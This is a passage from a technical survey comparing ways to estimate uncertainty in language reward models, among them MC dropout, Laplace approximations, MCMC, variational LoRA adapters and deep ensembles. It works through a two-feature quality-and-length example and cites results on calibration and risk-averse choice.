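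The method trains one network, but it needs T forward passes per answer, which can run in parallel. The version in *RewardUQ* needs less compute because it puts the masks just before the final layer, so only that layer has to run repeatedly. It also trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), instead of adding a separate reward head. The reward is then λ · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, which comes from inverting the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

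In the example, both fitted weights are 0.549. Let dropout at rate 0.1 remove each feature with probability 0.1, and divide the surviving features by 0.9 to preserve the mean. The variance for the long answer is then

0.549² · (1² + 3²) · (0.1/0.9) = 0.335,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. (Using one mask per pair during training as well would lower the weights to 0.52 and the spread to 0.55.) The number of comparisons does not appear in this calculation, so the spread would be the same after a million comparisons with the same proportion of labels.

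Osband and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss is an average over the data and the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) quotes a similar objection from the inventors of deep ensembles, that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. Tuning the dropout rate on the data partly addresses this, but Osband and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee anything about the remaining error.

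Dropout can also rank answers wrongly by uncertainty, which is more harmful than a wrong overall scale because a developer can't correct it by multiplying every spread by a constant. For an excellent long answer with features (3, 3), the reward is three times the sum of the weights, so its exact standard deviation is 0.22. The poor long answer has an exact standard deviation of 2.83. Dropout reverses their order, giving 0.78 for the excellent answer and 0.58 for the poor one. The spread from dropout depends on the size of each feature's contribution to the score, which in this example has little to do with how uncertain the reward remains after the comparisons.

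### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Laplace Redux* that it works on an already trained network.

1. Train the network with weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ. The result ŵ is the most probable set of weights.
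2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at ŵ. It is large in directions where a small change in the weights would spoil the fit.
3. Treat the weights as Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.
4. For a new answer, compute the gradient J of its reward with respect to the weights, and treat the reward as linear in the weights. Its variance is then

Var[r(x, y)] ≈ Jᵀ H⁻¹ J.

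The same covariance matrix gives the variance of the difference between two rewards if J is replaced by the difference between their gradients.

For a linear head on a fixed embedding z, the gradient J is simply z. Writing p for the predicted probability of each recorded choice, the Hessian is

H = I/τ² + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

In the example, τ = 1 and p(1 − p) averages 0.1875, so the 1,000 pairs add a total of 187.5 to each of the four entries. The matrix therefore has 188.5 on the diagonal and 187.5 off it. Its curvature is 376 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (−1, 1). The long answer's features split into (1, 1) and (−2, 2), whose squared lengths are 2 and 8, so the variance is 2/376 + 8/1 = 8.005 and the standard deviation is 2.83.

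The effect of simplifying H depends on what is left out. *RewardUQ* omits the factors p(1 − p) to update the matrix with less computation as data arrive. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation of the sum from 0.07 to 0.03 but leaves that of the long answer at 2.83. Keeping only the diagonal of H is much worse. The long answer's variance becomes (1² + 3²)/188.5, for a standard deviation of 0.23. With 100,000 comparisons the standard deviation falls to 0.02, although none of the additional data distinguish quality from length. Daxberger and colleagues likewise found that diagonal approximations performed significantly worse on image tasks than approximations that keep correlations within a layer.

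#### Which weights to include

A model with 7 billion weights would need a Hessian of 7 billion by 7 billion entries. The solution that needs the least compute restricts the Gaussian to the last layer. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes this as a Gaussian over the last layer's weights multiplied by a point mass on all the others, which makes explicit the assumption that the earlier layers are exactly right. Step 4 is exact because the reward is linear in the last layer's weights, but like an ensemble of heads, the approximation misses uncertainty about features that the earlier layers have merged. In the image experiments of Daxberger and colleagues, the last-layer version added almost nothing to the running time of a single network, while deep ensembles and the MCMC method they tested took two to five times as long.

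Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, extended the method to LoRA adapters throughout the network. Their adapters for a 7-billion-weight model have about 6 million weights, so a full Hessian would still have 36 trillion entries. They instead approximate each layer's block of the Hessian by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. One of these matrices is tiny because its dimensions equal the LoRA rank. The other can be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid storing, so they compress it to low rank.

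Samplawski and colleagues measured memory use on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The Laplace method on adapters needed far more memory than any other method they tested, and the gap grew with model size. It was also slower than a single deterministic adapter, although it draws no samples of the weights. These results are compatible with *Laplace Redux*, which reports negligible overhead only for the last-layer version of the method.

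#### Where the Gaussian can go wrong

The spread from a Laplace approximation matches posterior uncertainty if the posterior is a single Gaussian and the reward is nearly linear in the weights across its width. Both conditions nearly hold in the example. In a deep network, the Gaussian is widest in the directions that the data constrain least, so the formula extrapolates the gradient furthest where the data support this least. The approximation also leaves out other sets of weights that fit the data equally well. Averaging over several separately trained networks, each with its own Laplace approximation, can cover some of them.

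The value of τ also needs care. Both *Laplace Redux* and the work on LoRA adapters recommend choosing it by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data after averaging over the prior, because this requires no validation set. In the example, the data constrain only the sum of the weights, so this method picks the τ that makes a sum of 1.10 most probable, about 0.78. The standard deviation for the long answer is then 2.2. If only 55 per cent of the labels had favoured the larger answer, τ would be 0.13 and the standard deviation 0.38, even though the comparisons would still provide no information about the relative weights of quality and length. The standard deviation falls because the method assumes that the unknown difference between the weights has the same scale as their known sum.

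In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply the Laplace approximation to reward models, using the Bradley–Terry formula as the likelihood. They subtract a multiple of the resulting standard deviation or variance from the reward, which reduced overoptimisation in their best-of-n tests. They also combine the approximation with an ensemble of m reward models. They treat the members as independent, so the average reward has variance (1/m²) Σ Λ_i, where Λ_i is the Laplace variance of member i.

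That formula is right for the average of m independent quantities, but the members are m approximations to a posterior over one unknown reward function. In the example, four members that each have a standard deviation of 2.83 give a combined standard deviation of 1.41, and adding more members would shrink it towards zero even without new comparisons. An equal mixture of the members' Gaussians would instead have a variance equal to the average of the Λ_i plus the variance between the members' means, so its standard deviation here would be at least 2.83.

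### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Dropout and Laplace fix the shape of the approximate posterior in advance. MCMC methods instead move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate version for neural networks, treats the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a particle sliding across it without friction. Each round has three steps.

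1. Give the particle a push of random size and direction.
2. Simulate its path in small steps, using the gradient of the landscape over the whole dataset at each step.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the change in total energy caused by the finite step size. Otherwise stay at the old point.

The third step corrects the errors of the second, so the draws eventually follow the exact posterior, assuming the chain has run long enough to reach all the important regions.

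*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) recommends a path of length πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. On a Gaussian landscape of that width, the particle makes a quarter turn, so its final position depends only on the random push and not on where it started. This happens to the difference between the weights in the example, so one path of length π/2 gives a fresh, exact draw of that difference.

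The sum of the weights makes the method computationally demanding. The simulation becomes unstable if its steps exceed twice the width of the narrowest direction. With 1,000 comparisons that width is 0.052, and a path of length π/2 needs at least 16 steps. With 100,000 comparisons the path needs at least 153 steps, and each step processes a hundred times as much data. The method therefore needs a lot of computation when preference data settle some questions very precisely and leave others open.

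Real networks need far more computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran the method on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer image classifier, which is tiny compared with language models, and a single draw could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Larger steps did not help much, because raising the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 cut the average acceptance probability from 72 to 12.5 per cent. They offer the method as a reference for judging approximations that need less computation, and do not recommend it for practical use.

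#### Cheaper chains

Stochastic-gradient MCMC computes each gradient on a small batch of data. Its simplest form, Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

w ← w − (ε/2) · g + √ε · ξ,

where g is the batch's estimate of the gradient of the negative log posterior, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and ε is the step size. Without the noise this would be ordinary training by gradient descent. Izmailov and colleagues explain why the result is biased: the method usually skips the accept-or-reject step, and the randomness of the batches disturbs the distribution to which the chain settles.

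A third problem in the example is that chains move slowly in open directions. With a million comparisons, ε must stay below about 0.00001, or the sum of the weights becomes unstable. Only the weak pull of the prior and the small injected noise move a chain in the direction of the difference. If all chains start at zero and make 10,000 steps, which is one pass through the data at 100 comparisons per step, they would give the long answer a spread of 0.87. Reaching the correct spread of 2.83 takes many more passes. If a developer stopped when the training loss levelled off, the chain would look finished even though it had barely explored the direction of the difference.

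Running MCMC on only the last layer avoids most of the computation. Each answer's embedding is computed once, and the difference z⁺ − z⁻ is stored for each pair. Testing a proposed set of weights then takes only one dot product per pair, and the sampler accepts the proposal with probability min(1, posterior density of the proposed weights / posterior density of the current weights). Brown, Coleman and colleagues' method for Atari games works this way, using features learned beforehand and then held fixed. In the two-feature example, a long enough chain gives 2.83.

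Unlike a last-layer Laplace approximation, MCMC on the last layer doesn't assume the posterior is Gaussian, which helps when the comparisons are few or nearly unanimous and the posterior is skewed. It still assumes that the earlier layers are right. Even a perfect sampler run on merged features would return a standard deviation of 0.07 for the long answer and pass every convergence check.

### Variational LoRA methods

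Variational methods choose a family of distributions q and train its parameters to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

which is equivalent to making the KL divergence from q to the posterior as small as the family allows. Several recent methods do this for LoRA adapters. Samplawski and colleagues compare BLoB, which learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A, with ScalaBL, which learns them only for a vector whose length is the LoRA rank. A third method in the benchmark, TFB, skips the variational training. It adds noise of a single scale to a finished adapter and searches for the largest scale that keeps performance on familiar data within a tolerance. All three draw sets of weights and run the network once for each, ten times per input in the benchmark.

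The restriction on q can be severe. If q treats the two weights in the example as independent, its best variance for each is about 1/188.5, and the spread for the long answer is 0.23, the same as for the diagonal Laplace approximation. The data have fixed the sum of the weights, so one can rise only if the other falls, and a distribution with independent weights cannot represent this. BLoB makes the same independence assumption about the entries of A. A single noise scale, as in TFB, has a related weakness, because it cannot be large in directions the data leave uncertain and small in directions they determine.

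*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer family of distributions. It generates A and B from small random matrices, which pass through a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation that can produce correlations and skewed shapes. This adds about 0.42 million parameters, and training takes about 1.2 times as much computation as for ordinary LoRA. This family could in principle represent the trade-off between quality and length, if it is learned in training.

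### The decision in the example

Suppose the agent must choose between the long answer and a plain one with features (0.4, 0.4). The plain answer's reward is 0.4 times the sum of the weights. Its mean is 0.44, and the comparisons determine this reward well. If the agent maximised the mean, it would choose the long answer, whose mean is 1.10. Instead it maximises CVaR at α = 0.05, which for a Gaussian equals the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. Under the exact posterior, the long answer's CVaR is 1.10 − 2.06 · 2.83, or about −4.7. The dropout figures in the table come from listing the four possible masks.

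| Approximation | Spread, long answer | CVaR, long answer | CVaR, plain answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, full Laplace, or MCMC run to convergence | 2.83 | −4.7 | 0.38 | plain |
| Ensemble anchored to draws from the prior | 2.83 | −4.7 | 0.44 | plain |
| MC dropout at rate 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.20 | plain |
| Unanchored ensemble, initial spread 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.44 | long |
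| Diagonal Laplace, or variational with independent weights | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.35 | long |
| Exact posterior over one merged feature | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.38 | long |

An agent that uses dropout makes the right choice for a poor reason. Its caution comes from the 9 per cent of masks that drop length and keep quality, under which the long answer scores −0.61. The agent would be just as cautious if a million comparisons had shown that people value length.

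The unanchored ensemble leads to the wrong choice by a narrow margin. The agent would have chosen the plain answer if the standard deviation of the ensemble's starting weights had been above 0.11 instead of 0.1. The exact posterior would lead to the same wrong choice if each weight had a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and there were enough comparisons to outweigh that prior on the sum.

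## Closeness to the exact posterior and behaviour on unfamiliar data

With only two weights, one can compute the exact posterior and see which approximations mislead a cautious agent. Nobody can do this for a real network, so researchers usually judge an approximation by its accuracy and calibration on test data. Good test results do not show that the approximation is close to the posterior or that its spread grows on unfamiliar inputs. The most direct evidence on both points comes from a research group that used enough computation to get near the exact posterior for small image and text classifiers.

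### A near-exact reference

Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with gradients computed on the full training set. Their main test used 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 networks. Each draw took 70,248 gradient steps, so the whole run needed about 61 million passes through the training data. They also sampled 1,200 networks that classify film reviews.

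No test can prove that such chains have converged. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the three chains together produced more varied predictions than each chain did alone. For 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the film reviews, pooling the chains increased the variance by little or nothing. Some individual weights failed the same check badly, but this is less serious because decisions depend on uncertainty about the function, and networks with different weights can compute the same function, for instance if two hidden units swap places. Sampling can have an advantage even in estimating uncertainty about the function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that posterior sampling captures some uncertainty in oversized networks that deep ensembles do not fully represent.

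### How close the approximations came

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's average prediction with that of HMC using two measures. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which both methods give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

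| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, best variant | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, plain Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
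| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Even two HMC runs differ somewhat, so the agreement between them is a practical ceiling for the other methods. On ordinary images, the ensemble came about as close to HMC as plain Langevin dynamics did, and closer than the variational method, although many researchers regard ensembles as non-Bayesian. On corrupted images, every method moved further from the reference. The ensemble's total variation from HMC nearly doubled, to 0.220, so it was less faithful on the unfamiliar inputs where a cautious agent would most rely on it.

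These figures are only indirect evidence about risk-sensitive decisions because both measures compare average predictions. Suppose half the networks drawn from the posterior give an answer a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable and the other half give it 10 per cent. An approximation in which every network says 50 per cent has the same average, so its total variation from the posterior is zero, but it has no tail for an agent to avoid. Within the HMC chains, successive draws also disagreed sharply on some test images, alternating between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. Averaging such draws can produce well-calibrated predictions, but a tail objective would respond to the draws near 0.

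### Why the reference did badly on corrupted images

HMC had the highest accuracy in the table on ordinary images but the lowest on corrupted ones, slightly below a single conventionally trained network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. At the highest intensity of a corruption that makes images blocky, HMC's accuracy was 44 per cent and a single network's was 69 per cent, although HMC was more than five percentage points ahead on clean images.

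Their simplest example comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight that multiplies it never affects a training prediction. The likelihood is then the same for every value of that weight, and if the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random weight there, and if noise brightens the corner of a test image, these weights pass the noise on to the next layer.

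The same argument applies whenever the training inputs do not vary in some direction. If two pixels always have equal brightness, for example, the data do not determine the difference between their weights, just as with quality and length. Izmailov and colleagues proved this in a follow-up for fully connected layers and for the small patches that convolutional layers process. They then added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This sharply reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but had little effect on a conventionally trained network. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

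Conventional training avoids the problem because weight decay pushes unused weights to zero, so whatever appears in the new direction doesn't affect the network's output. The average of several such networks is also unaffected, which explains why deep ensembles did well too.

### The same weights can warn a cautious agent

An example shows why poor average predictions can coexist with useful uncertainty. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as max(0, quality + w · novelty), where novelty was zero throughout the training data. The weight w has a standard normal prior, and the data determine everything else. The agent must choose between an unfamiliar answer with quality 1 and novelty 3, and a familiar answer with quality 0.8 and novelty 0.

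| | Mean score, unfamiliar answer | Standard deviation | CVaR at α = 0.05 | Score of familiar answer | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.76 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.8 | familiar |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | unfamiliar |

If the novelty, like the corner pixels, has no real effect on an answer's value, the correct score is 1. The ensemble's mean is then right, and the exact posterior's is 0.76 too high because the max function sets negative scores to zero and keeps the positive ones. But if people might strongly dislike this kind of novelty, the ensemble doesn't reflect that possibility, while the exact posterior assigns a 37 per cent probability to a score of zero. A posterior can therefore be worse for an agent that maximises the average and better for one that avoids bad cases.

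The mean is distorted only if the network is non-linear in its uncertain weights. Izmailov and colleagues note that in Bayesian linear regression the average prediction equals that of the single most probable model. Similarly, in the earlier example with quality and length, the long answer keeps a mean reward of 1.10 however uncertain the two weights are. This is a practical reason to use a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, which can flag an unfamiliar answer with little effect on the mean, provided that the features still reflect what is new about the answer.

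The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose for classifiers would be risky for a cautious agent. They give the first-layer weights a prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. On several kinds of corruption, this prior made the Bayesian average about as accurate as a deep ensemble, but the average was still less accurate than a single network when the image contrast changed. Using the prior amounts to assuming that whatever is absent from training probably doesn't matter. In the example, setting ε to 0.0001 would raise the unfamiliar answer's CVaR from 0 to 0.94, and the cautious agent would choose it.

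Neither behaviour is right in all cases. An agent that uses the standard prior will also refuse things that are new but harmless, and ignoring the new direction was correct for the corrupted digits. Which mistake is worse depends on whether new features of an answer tend to be irrelevant or dangerous, and we can't tell which from the training comparisons.

Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of the averaged prediction to tell CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives less confidence than a random familiar one. HMC, the reference posterior, did only slightly better than the deep ensemble, scoring 0.88 against 0.85 on photographs of house numbers and 0.857 against 0.853 on a related collection of everyday objects. A specialised detector based on distances between features, which uses no posterior,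 did better than both, with 0.99 on the house numbers and 0.88 on the objects. However, the test used overall confidence, which includes aleatoric uncertainty and could hide a larger difference in how much the draws disagree.

### Bayesian adapters on language models

Running HMC on a whole language model is far from feasible, so tests at that scale compare approximations by how well they perform. Samplawski and colleagues tested seven uncertainty methods on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, and on versions that also accept images. Six of the methods approximate a posterior over LoRA adapters: deep ensembles, MC dropout, Laplace, and the variational and noise-based methods BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. The seventh, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's logits (its scores before they become probabilities) by one constant fitted on held-out data.

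On a set of school science questions, temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as BLoB and TFB at every model size. Samplawski and colleagues attribute this to the choice of test, since accuracy on such questions depends mostly on knowledge from pretraining. On a similar benchmark, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. The adapters learned little there, so a posterior over their weights had little uncertainty to represent.

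Temperature scaling would help a cautious agent very little. It multiplies every gap between a reward model's scores by the same constant, so the top-scoring answer stays the same and unfamiliar answers are not penalised relative to familiar ones. Its success on the science questions means that good calibration on familiar questions is weak evidence of an informative posterior.

Samplawski and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on increasingly large training sets for a task about resolving ambiguous pronouns. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when there were few examples, but the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew. This is expected on test questions that resemble the training questions, where more data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. The spread should stay wide on inputs about which the extra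 data provide no information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, criticises the common practice of validating an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. In the quality-and-length example, an estimate that shrank in this way for the long answer would be wrong.

A test on medical images came closer to an agent facing unfamiliar inputs. Samplawski and colleagues added increasingly heavy noise to radiology images, asked the models questions about them, and measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities on wrong answers. This entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several answers. Under the heaviest noise, it stayed low for ordinary fine-tuned models. It was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace, but temperature scaling was again competitive. Some of the advantage may therefore come from less confident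 predictions in general rather than from detecting that the images were unusual.

Calibration results under other shifts are somewhat more favourable. Lin and colleagues found that their variational adapter reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, most when the test data differed from the training data. Adjustments made after training remained effective for small shifts. Unlike temperature scaling, the adapter can change its confidence by different amounts on different inputs, which would explain why its advantage grows with the shift.

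The strongest evidence for the Bayesian adapters came from active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples are labelled next. Samplawski and colleagues started with 10 labelled examples of a task that matches plotted curves to equations, and added the 10 most uncertain examples in each round. For the Bayesian methods, uncertainty meant disagreement between sampled networks. All of them except Laplace eventually assigned more probability to the correct answers than the non-Bayesian methods did, and ScalaBL did especially well. The improvement may come from choosing better examples or from Bayesian averaging itself, which also improved predictions on small training sets in the pronoun task, where it had no part in choosing the examples.

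Laplace used a lot of memory and performed inconsistently across datasets. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that it did poorly in active learning because it estimated the curvature of the loss from very few labels. The same problem would arise with a reward model for a new domain, which would also start with few comparisons.

### Does disagreement disappear in larger models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that ensembles become less informative as their members grow. The argument starts with an ensemble whose members are each the average of M networks. The variance between members then falls in proportion to 1/M. If single networks' estimates of an answer's reward vary with a standard deviation of 2, the estimates of members that each average 16 networks vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, although nobody has learned more about what people want.

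Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network does this internally, because its layers add up the contributions of many units. In line with this, a separate mathematical result shows that, under certain conditions of initialisation and training, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function regardless of their starting weights. In Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of 10 small digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which none of the networks had been trained on. Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting 10 different subnetworks from a single wide one, which is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

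A smaller spread is harmless for some uses. If disagreement falls by the same factor on all inputs, their ranking by disagreement stays the same, and a developer who penalises the standard deviation can compensate with a larger multiplier. In the digit experiments, wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from clothing. But when Kirsch grouped 24 photograph classifiers into larger and larger sub-ensembles, detection of unfamiliar images slowly got worse. A smaller spread matters more for an agent that takes the minimum over an ensemble, because the agent becomes less cautious as the spread shrinks unless someone rescales the members' scores first.

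*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar lack of disagreement between ensemble members in models that were not especially large. The networks processed graphs, such as links between traffic sensors, and members with different weights computed nearly the same function. When the test data shifted and errors increased, averaging the ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3 per cent. A Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty did better on the traffic data, so the networks' agreement on that data was unjustified.

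#### What the training procedure determines

Young proves that disagreement between separately trained networks can be far below or far above the true epistemic uncertainty. It can be too low when training has a single best solution. Suppose a hidden coin flip sets the probability that a label is 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the network's data contain no information about the coin. A network trained on many such problems learns to predict 0.5, the best single prediction. All members of the ensemble therefore agree, whereas half the draws from the posterior would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1. In Young's experiment, the correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 on an information scale, but the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

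The other case is linear regression with more weights than data points and no weight decay. As in the unanchored quality-and-length ensemble, the spread depends on the starting weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance for a new input is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance. The ensemble therefore ranks new inputs by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does, and only the overall scale is wrong. A developer who knew the right prior could fix this by rescaling.

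Developers usually train reward-model ensembles on one fixed dataset, so these ensembles are closer to the regression case. However, weight decay or a shared pretrained model can remove much of the spread in the members' predictions. How much the members disagree on an unfamiliar answer therefore depends on choices that developers often make for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

#### Would one larger model do as well?

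Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether disagreement between ensemble members adds anything to a single classifier's uncertainty estimate. Ensembles of image classifiers disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but disagreement was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images for which the individual members' predictions were equally uncertain. Across 13 ensembles and several kinds of shift, the remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. By contrast, they showed that exact Bayesian inference in a simpler model does produce extra variance on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples.

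They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. On this evidence, disagreement within an ensemble mostly indicates where a bigger model would do better.

However, a larger reward model can't fully replace an ensemble. A classifier's probabilities indicate how unsure it is, but a reward model gives a single answer only a score. It does give a preference probability for a pair of answers, but a value near 50 per cent may mean only that people are divided. The findings of Abe and colleagues are a reason to doubt that ensembles measure a reward model's uncertainty well, but they don't provide an alternative.

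Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026) reply to both arguments with measurements on language models. They split the avoidable error of an average ensemble member into two parts. The visible part is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, which depends on how much the members disagree. The invisible part is the avoidable error that remains after pooling, including every mistake the members share.

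Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts in several families of public models and in small models of their own that predict text character by character. In all of them, the visible part, disagreement, fell slowly with model size N, in proportion to N^(−γ) with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces it by 17 to 37 per cent. This confirms Kirsch's observation that disagreement shrinks. But the invisible part fell faster, by 32 to 53 per cent for the same increase, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error. How fast the share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text inherently is. In the larger public models, disagreement was also better than a single model's entropy at identifying contexts with high avoidable error, which counts against the conclusion of Abe and colleagues. Their view still mostly holds for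 accuracy, since most of the ensembles predicted text less well than one larger model with the same budget.

The shared errors of text predictors shrink as models grow because larger models fit their training text better. This improvement may not carry over to reward models, because a larger reward model would also fit its annotators' biases better, such as a preference for longer responses.

#### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

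Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured what happens when ensemble members share part of their training, which saves a lot of computation. They trained one network for part of the run, then made copies and finished training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. If b is the shared part of a total training budget T, the fraction of the visible part that disappears, compared with fully separate networks, is approximately

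0.857 · (b/T)^0.445.

Sharing half the training removes about 63 per cent of the visible disagreement between ensemble members, and by extrapolation, sharing 90 per cent would remove about 82 per cent. Ensembles of LoRA adapters lost more. When adapters were trained on a network that had completed 62.5 per cent of its training, pairs of them showed only a quarter to a half of the visible disagreement found between fully trained copies from the same point. Combined with the formula, this leaves roughly 8 to 15 per cent of what separate networks would have. Since the measure behaves like a variance when predictions are close, the standard deviation is about 28 to 39 per cent of its full value. A training penalty designed to encourage disagreement did not help, because it increased the spread mainly by making the individual members worse.

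Most reward-model ensembles start from one pretrained language model, so their members share nearly all of their training. The exact losses may differ for reward models, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured text prediction, whereas reward models learn a new task and often have separate random output heads. Their paper also cites favourable results for the diversity of LoRA ensembles in classification, but that work compared LoRA ensembles with other ensembles built on a shared model, not with separately pretrained networks. A developer who wants members that disagree about unfamiliar answers would have more reason to vary the pretrained model than to add adapters to the same one.

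## Calibration of uncertainty in language reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested an ensemble of reward models that shared a pretrained network. They did not optimise a policy against it. The ensemble was well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities matched how often people made each choice, but disagreement among its models did not predict its errors well.

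### An ensemble that was right on average

Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model several times and gave each copy a new random last layer that outputs a reward. They then fine-tuned each whole network on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using a different random half of the data for each copy. Their main model had 417 million weights. The copies' average prediction was well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

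Those predictions mix disagreement among people with epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving tested the epistemic part by using it for active learning. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons and selected the one the ensemble members disagreed on most for labeling, up to 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They note that a similar method had helped on about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks in earlier work.

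The failure could have come from the selection rule or the dataset, so Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities, and sampled new labels from it to train an ensemble. This let them compute the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They interpret the higher figure as the ensemble's variance explaining 13 per cent of the variance in error, and they call the estimates low in quality.

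Even an exact posterior could give a correlation as low as 0.36, because it predicts only the typical size of an error. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the comparisons and 2 for the other half, and the posterior matches these values. The rank correlation between the standard deviation and the size of the error is then 0.35, rising to 0.60 if the standard deviations are 1 and 4. The ensemble may therefore have missed real differences in uncertainty, or uncertainty may have varied little across the summaries. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that summarisation is a narrow task on which random selection may be hard to beat.

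Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. If so, staying close to that model saves labels but removes the diversity that an ensemble needs. They suggest pretraining several models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that differences introduced before reward-model fine-tuning help an ensemble more than differences introduced only during it, but that all the members can still share some errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. Pretraining several models may therefore achieve less than Gleave and Irving hoped.

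### Comparing four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a language reward model.

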